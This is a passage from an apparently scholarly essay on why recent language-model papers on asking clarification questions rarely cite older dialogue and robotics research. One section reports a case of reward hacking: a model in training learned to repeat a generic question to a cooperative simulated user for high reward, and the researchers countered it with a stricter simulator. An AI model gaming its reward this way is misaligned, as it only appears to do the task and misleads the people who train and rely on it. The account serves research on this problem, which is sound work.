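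Six papers chosen for their subject can't represent a whole field. A missing citation doesn't show that an idea was unknown, since researchers also learn from courses and colleagues. KnowNo, for instance, is only one step away from the older robot experiments through *Vision-and-Dialog Navigation*, whose co-author Maya Cakmak compared kinds of robot questions with Thomaz in 2012.

### How far back language research usually cites

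Larger studies suggest that papers in this field normally cite mostly recent work. *Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) examined the ages of the works cited in about 71,500 papers on language processing. Around 62% of the cited works had appeared in the five years before the paper that cited them, and only about 17% were more than ten years old. The typical age of cited works rose from 1990 to 2014 and then began to fall.

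In the five lists from 2026, six of the 216 entries, or about 3%, are more than ten years old. At a rate of 17%, there would be about 37. Part of the difference is because many entries in Liu and colleagues' list are announcements and manuals for the models they tested. The 17% is also an average over several decades of papers, so it is probably too high a standard for 2026.

In *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, Nguyen and Eger (2024) questioned whether language researchers are unusual in citing mostly recent work. They compared about 300,000 preprints from 15 fields, posted between 2013 and 2022. In the areas of AI they studied, the average age of a cited work fell from over 12 years to under seven. They attributed this to how quickly these fields produce new work, rather than to a bias among language researchers. If a field publishes several times as many papers as it did a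 decade ago, recent papers will make up more of each reference list even if its researchers read the old ones as carefully as before.

That explains a decline in old citations in general. It doesn't explain why the few old works that remain are mostly about statistics.

### An idea handed down and an idea found again

The idea of grounding, the process by which people establish understanding, clearly carried over to language model research. In 1999 Paek and Horvitz used Clark's account of this process to diagnose failures in a computer receptionist. In 2025 Horvitz co-wrote *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, which looked for the same process in logs of people talking to language models, though the receptionist's method of diagnosing failures did not carry over.

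The clearest rediscovery concerns simulated users. In 2005, Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues warned about dialogue policies that succeed only with the simulated user they trained on. A version of this problem arose in 2026 during the development of the information-gain method. The first simulated user was cooperative and revealed more of its goal in response to almost any question. The model in training soon learned to ask repeatedly, "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" This earned high rewards but failed on harder tasks that required precise questions.

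They replaced the simulated user with a stricter one, which answered vague questions with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked." They used the strict version for training and the cooperative one for testing, so the final model couldn't succeed just by exploiting the user it had practised on. The paper describes the problem as one the researchers noticed in preliminary experiments, and cites no earlier work on simulated users for dialogue systems. They may still have known of it from reinforcement learning, where programs often find unintended ways to earn a reward.

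The same kind of failure occurred with an older, simpler program and with a language model. This strengthens the 2005 finding and suggests that the failure comes from training against a simulated person, regardless of the technology used for the simulation. Knowing the older result would probably have saved the researchers some work, though they caught the problem before their main experiments.

### Why there are so few citations

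Separate conferences account for part of the break. Horvitz presented his principles at a conference on human-computer interaction, and Cakmak and Thomaz presented theirs at one on human-robot interaction, so a researcher who follows only language conferences could easily have missed both. But Roy and colleagues presented their POMDP dialogue manager at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in 2000. Li and colleagues begin their history with Rao and Daumé's paper on ranking clarification questions, which appeared at the 2018 meeting of the same association.

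Changes in vocabulary could also hide the older work. Liu and colleagues treat a clarification question as a form of abstention, and Matsnev writes of request uncertainty, while the older papers use the terms confirmation, repair and initiative. A search for "grounding" today will mostly turn up work on the word's other meanings. Vocabulary can't explain the missing POMDP papers, however, because the papers on KnowNo, CIGAsk and the information-gain method all use the term POMDP. A search for it together with "dialogue" would have turned up the older systems.

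Researchers may instead have seen that literature and concluded that its reliance on hand-built schemas made it obsolete. Two papers show signs of this attitude towards more recent work. Li and colleagues describe Suri and colleagues' 2025 method as working inside a fixed tool-call schema, and the information-gain paper contrasts its approach with methods that choose from fixed lists of questions. Neither paper makes this argument about the dialogue managers of the 2000s, so it remains a guess. The argument would also be a poor reason to ignore Horvitz's rule or the warning about simulated users, because neither depends on a schema of goals.

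Some of the older work is irrelevant to these papers. Su and Cardie measured how often models ask for clarification of typed factual questions, so a planner built to handle noisy speech input would not have changed their experiment. Liu and colleagues needed tasks, tools and a scoring method, which they could take from recent tests of agents. Irrelevance is a weaker explanation for the papers that train a model to ask, because their researchers had to choose a reward and build a simulated user, as the designers of the older systems did.

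A shared origin may explain more than any of these. The information-gain paper takes its central formula from a 1995 review of experimental design, a branch of statistics for choosing informative experiments. Tellex and colleagues had used the same quantity in 2012 to choose a robot's questions. Someone who knows the statistics can derive the method without reading about the robot, even though the result will look as if it came from the robot work and the link was forgotten. Because both groups began with the same formula, their agreement is weaker evidence for the method than two independent experiments would be.

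The older researchers learned from watching people which questions they find tiresome or leave unanswered. No formula predicts this, so researchers who get the mathematics from statistics still have to take these findings from the older papers or repeat the experiments.
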